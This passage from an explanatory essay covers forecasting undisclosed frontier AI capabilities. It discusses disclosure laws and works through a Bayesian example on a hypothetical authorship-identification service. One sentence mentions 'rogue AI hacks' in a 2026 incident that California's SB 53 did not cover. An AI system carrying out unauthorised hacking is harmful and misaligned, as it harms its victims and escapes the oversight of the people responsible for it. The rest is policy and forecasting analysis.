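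In Europe, companies are supposed to describe how they use a model, including to develop other models, in the detailed report. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for systems used only in-house is the much more general safety framework. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use.

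Even the officials will not hear about most withheld capabilities. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The laws concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A company like PimEyes or ElevenLabs would probably be too small to have to report anything, and a large company with a face search tool could reasonably say that the tool posed no catastrophic risk.

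A missing incident report is also weak evidence that nothing happened. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's 2026 hacking incident. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, California still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

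The public will get somewhat more information in the next few years. California's first annual summary of incidents, with company names removed, is due from January 2027. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires yearly independent audits from 2028 and makes companies publish redacted copies. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks and auditors based inside companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on November 18, but audits in California are still voluntary.

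Regular test scores for internal models would be the most useful disclosure for a forecaster. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report how their internal models do on a few public benchmarks at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. It also suggests that they disclose what share of their internal computing goes to unreleased models. Companies could give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. If they published the scores, forecasters could use them to estimate the internal lead instead of relying on gossip.

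### A worked forecast

A hypothetical service can identify the author of an anonymous post from writing style alone, choosing correctly among a million people nine times out of ten. Nobody sells such a service. All the numbers below are invented.

In step 1, the forecaster asks whether any developer has the capability now and whether the public will be able to buy it within a year.

**Step 2.** Four large companies and one start-up that builds on open-weight models could have it. For simplicity, assume that either all five have had it for a year or none has.

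**Step 3.** Each large company would have released it by now with probability 0.5 if nothing held it back. There is a 50 percent chance that fear of a privacy scandal is restraining all four. The start-up does not share that fear, but it is short of money, so its release probability is 0.4. The chance of seeing no product if the capability exists is therefore

$$P(A \mid C) = \left(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5^4\right) \times 0.6 \approx 0.32$$

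**Step 4.** A government tester with access to one company's model reports that the model usually picked the right author out of 1,000. That is much easier than picking from a million, but the forecaster judges the result four times as likely if the full capability exists as if it doesn't. No company has announced the capability. The chance of no announcement is 60 percent if a company has the capability and 100 percent if none does, so the lack of one multiplies the odds by 0.6.

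**Step 5.** From other research, the forecaster started at 40 percent, or odds of 0.67. The missing product lowers the odds to 0.21, a probability of 18 percent. The two signs then raise them:

$$0.21 \times 4 \times 0.6 \approx 0.51$$

That is a probability of 34 percent that somebody has the capability now.

**Step 6.** If it exists, restraint is very probably in force, since otherwise one of the four large companies would likely have released it. Suppose the start-up has a 40 percent chance of releasing it in the coming year, as before, and there is a 20 percent chance that the large companies' restraint breaks down and one of them releases it. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52 percent. If the capability does not exist yet, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone develops it within the year, and then a 30 percent chance that they also release it in time,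 which makes 9 percent. Altogether,

$$0.34 \times 0.52 + 0.66 \times 0.09 \approx 0.24$$

The same forecaster should therefore give a 34 percent chance that the capability exists now, a 54 percent chance that it will exist within a year (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3), and a 24 percent chance that the public will be able to buy it by then. If a new product has a one in four chance of reaching a million users in that time, the chance that a million people will be using this capability within a year is only 6 percent. Quoting just one of these figures as "the chance of AI that can unmask anonymous writers" could mislead people badly.

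The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the chance of common restraint among the large companies.

| Chance of common restraint, q | Capability exists, after the missing product | After the two other signs as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 42% |
| 1 | 29% | 49% |

Raising q from 0 to 0.25 nearly quadruples the final estimate, while raising it from 0.25 to 1 somewhat more than doubles it. The forecaster should therefore think hardest about whether a shared restraint is a realistic possibility at all. Even when q is 1, the missing product lowers the estimate from 40 to 29 percent, because the start-up is free to release one and has not.

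### When nothing could count against the claim

The procedure can also produce a belief that no evidence could weaken. Suppose the forecaster is sure that fear restrains the large companies, then decides that the start-up must be afraid too and that all five would keep the capability secret. The missing product and the missing announcement no longer lower the odds, but the government test still multiplies them by four. The estimate rises to 73 percent, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the technology.

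Suppose a rumor would appear with probability 0.5 if a capability existed and 0.25 if it did not. Hearing a rumor should raise a 40 percent belief in the capability to 57 percent. Hearing none should lower it to 31 percent, because the chance of no rumor is 0.5 if the capability exists and 0.75 if it does not. A forecaster who updates on rumors but not on their absence will become more confident over time, whether or not the capability exists.

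Flerov's argument avoided this flaw. He treated the disappearance of fission papers as a sign of a bomb project, so a steady supply of new ones would have weakened his case. Someone who infers a secret project whether or not papers appear learns nothing from the papers.

A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance what would lower the estimate, and by how much. In the worked example, the restraint might end because one large company launched a rough version of the service and met little anger. If a year then passed and still nobody sold one that worked, q for that year would be close to zero, and the estimate should fall to about 6 percent, as in the first row of the table. If the forecaster would instead find another reason to stay at 73 percent, the estimate does not depend on the evidence.
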